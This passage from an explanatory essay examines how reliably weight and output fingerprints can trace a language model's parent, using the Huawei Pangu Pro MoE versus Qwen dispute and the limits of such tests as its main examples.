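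A scan of a hub would probably produce more false matches than the example. Stemma's 1% false-positive rate applies to one pair of models, but a hub that doesn't know the parent has to try many. If it compared each upload with 37 base models, as modelDNA does, and the errors were independent, an innocent model would have a 31% chance of matching at least one of them. In the example, the hub would then flag about 3,000 innocent models. Nikolić and colleagues reduce this problem by picking the model that most resembles the suspect and running the significance tests only on that one.

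The base-rate problem has little effect on the exact weight test, because the test gives related models extremely small p-values. Checking 9,900 innocent models against 37 bases takes 366,300 comparisons. With a cut-off of one in a billion, the expected number of false matches is about 0.0004, and the test would still easily detect the related pairs that Zhu and colleagues list. Hubs have the weights of every model they host, so they can use this test wherever the architectures match. The problem is most serious for models that outsiders can only query.

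An output test could still serve as a first step. In the original example, a flagged model has a 46% chance of being a hidden derivative, up from 1% before the test, which is enough to justify a closer look. If the hub then ran a second test with the same error rates on the 184 flagged models, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 72 true accusations and one false accusation would remain. Two output tests might well be wrong about the same models, so a weight test would be a better second step.

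Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative. Their tool names a parent only when it estimates the probability at 90% or more, and labels anything from 50% to 90% as suggestive. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should use Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. False accusations may also be deliberate, since *SELF* (2025) reports that an accuser can manipulate some earlier fingerprint methods to show a match between unrelated models. A company accused based on a fingerprint should therefore be able to have someone else repeat the test.

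These detection rates are high enough to matter to a company that would rather not name its parent model. In the earlier example, the company was better off staying silent as long as the chance of discovery, $d$, was below 80%. Stemma's detection rate of 87.8% is above that threshold. But $d$ also depends on whether anybody runs the test. If people test one model in ten, $d$ is about 9%, and the company is again better off staying silent.

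### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

A July 2025 dispute over the origin of a Huawei model rested mainly on a fingerprint. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that only part of the network handles each token. On 4 July, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI argued in a paper posted on GitHub that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

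*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six names. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Yoon and colleagues built the fingerprint from a language model's attention matrices, which control how it relates the words of a text to one another. Each layer has four of these matrices, and they computed the standard deviation of the numbers in each one. For each of the four types, the standard deviations form a curve that rises and falls from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, they put the models' curves on a common scale and measured how closely the curves correlate.

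For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also shows that the curves barely changed in several known fine-tunes and stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled one of its own models. zhangxinyue reports that the post cited, as further evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

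Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The lab acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on other open-source models, and said it had marked the copyright as the licences require (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

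That is a plausible explanation for the copyright notice, but not for the similarity between the weights.

Some commenters on Chinese forums reasonably objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are related. A standard deviation reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single one, and models with similar designs and training could end up with similar curves. The paper gives no false-positive rate for its statistic. It mentions p-values for the correlations, but these normally test whether a correlation differs from zero, and most of the paper's other pairs also have correlations well above zero. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's. Yoon and colleagues also accuse Huawei of possible fabrication and say the model's main contributors probably knew of the misconduct, which no measurement of weights could establish.

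Still, 0.927 is striking against that background, and a shared origin would easily explain it. The news reports contain no competing measurement from Huawei. By 7 July, Alibaba hadn't commented and the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. The calculation shouldn't have been hard to repeat, since Huawei had released the weights and the statistic takes one standard command per matrix. The difficulty was that nobody had agreed beforehand how high a correlation would count as proof. Zhu and colleagues had published their tests that February, including the version for models with different architectures, and a neutral expert could have applied them to Pangu and produced much stronger evidence for one side or the other.

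Whether Pangu Pro MoE descends from Qwen is still unresolved. Huawei could deny it even though its accusers had the weights of both models, because their test had no known error rate. Cursor, by contrast, didn't try to deny its parent model, whose name anyone could read.

### What the tests can't show

**The parent must be among the candidates.** All of these tests compare the suspect only with models the tester includes. If B started from a model that A never published, or from an obscure one outside the tester's collection, the result will be "no match", the same as for a model trained from scratch. A hub could compare each upload with every model it hosts, but that would take millions of comparisons, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate would be useless at that scale.

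**Some kinds of descent leave little trace in the weights.** In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so weight tests can't detect the connection. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent. Stemma's benchmark includes distilled models among its related pairs, so output tests may be better at detecting distillation. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) says weight fingerprints are also typically weak after merging, unless the method specifically allows for merging, as modelDNA does.

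**Several methods assume that the publisher isn't trying to evade them.** Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both say they didn't test against someone who knows the method and adapts to it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust, and they don't claim their own tool would withstand every attempt.

Evading detection takes more skill than deleting a model card, and some methods damage the model. A publisher also can't be sure which tests people will run later. If B's model is available for download, a test invented in 2030 can still reveal its parent. That risk should worry a well-known company more than an attacker with a disposable account.

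Identifying a model's parent does not prove that the publisher did anything wrong. A test could have shown that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but not whether Cursor had permission to use it. A test also can't show whether a publisher hid the parent deliberately or left the field blank out of carelessness.

**Descent doesn't identify who released the model.** A match between B's upload and A's weights shows where the weights came from, but not who B is. This matters most with malicious publishers, who mainly want to hide their identity. To find them, an investigator would need something like the hub's account records or the login behind a signature. If a criminal's model turns out to descend from Llama 2, so do a great many models from other publishers, and the only party the test identifies is Meta, which had nothing to do with the crime.
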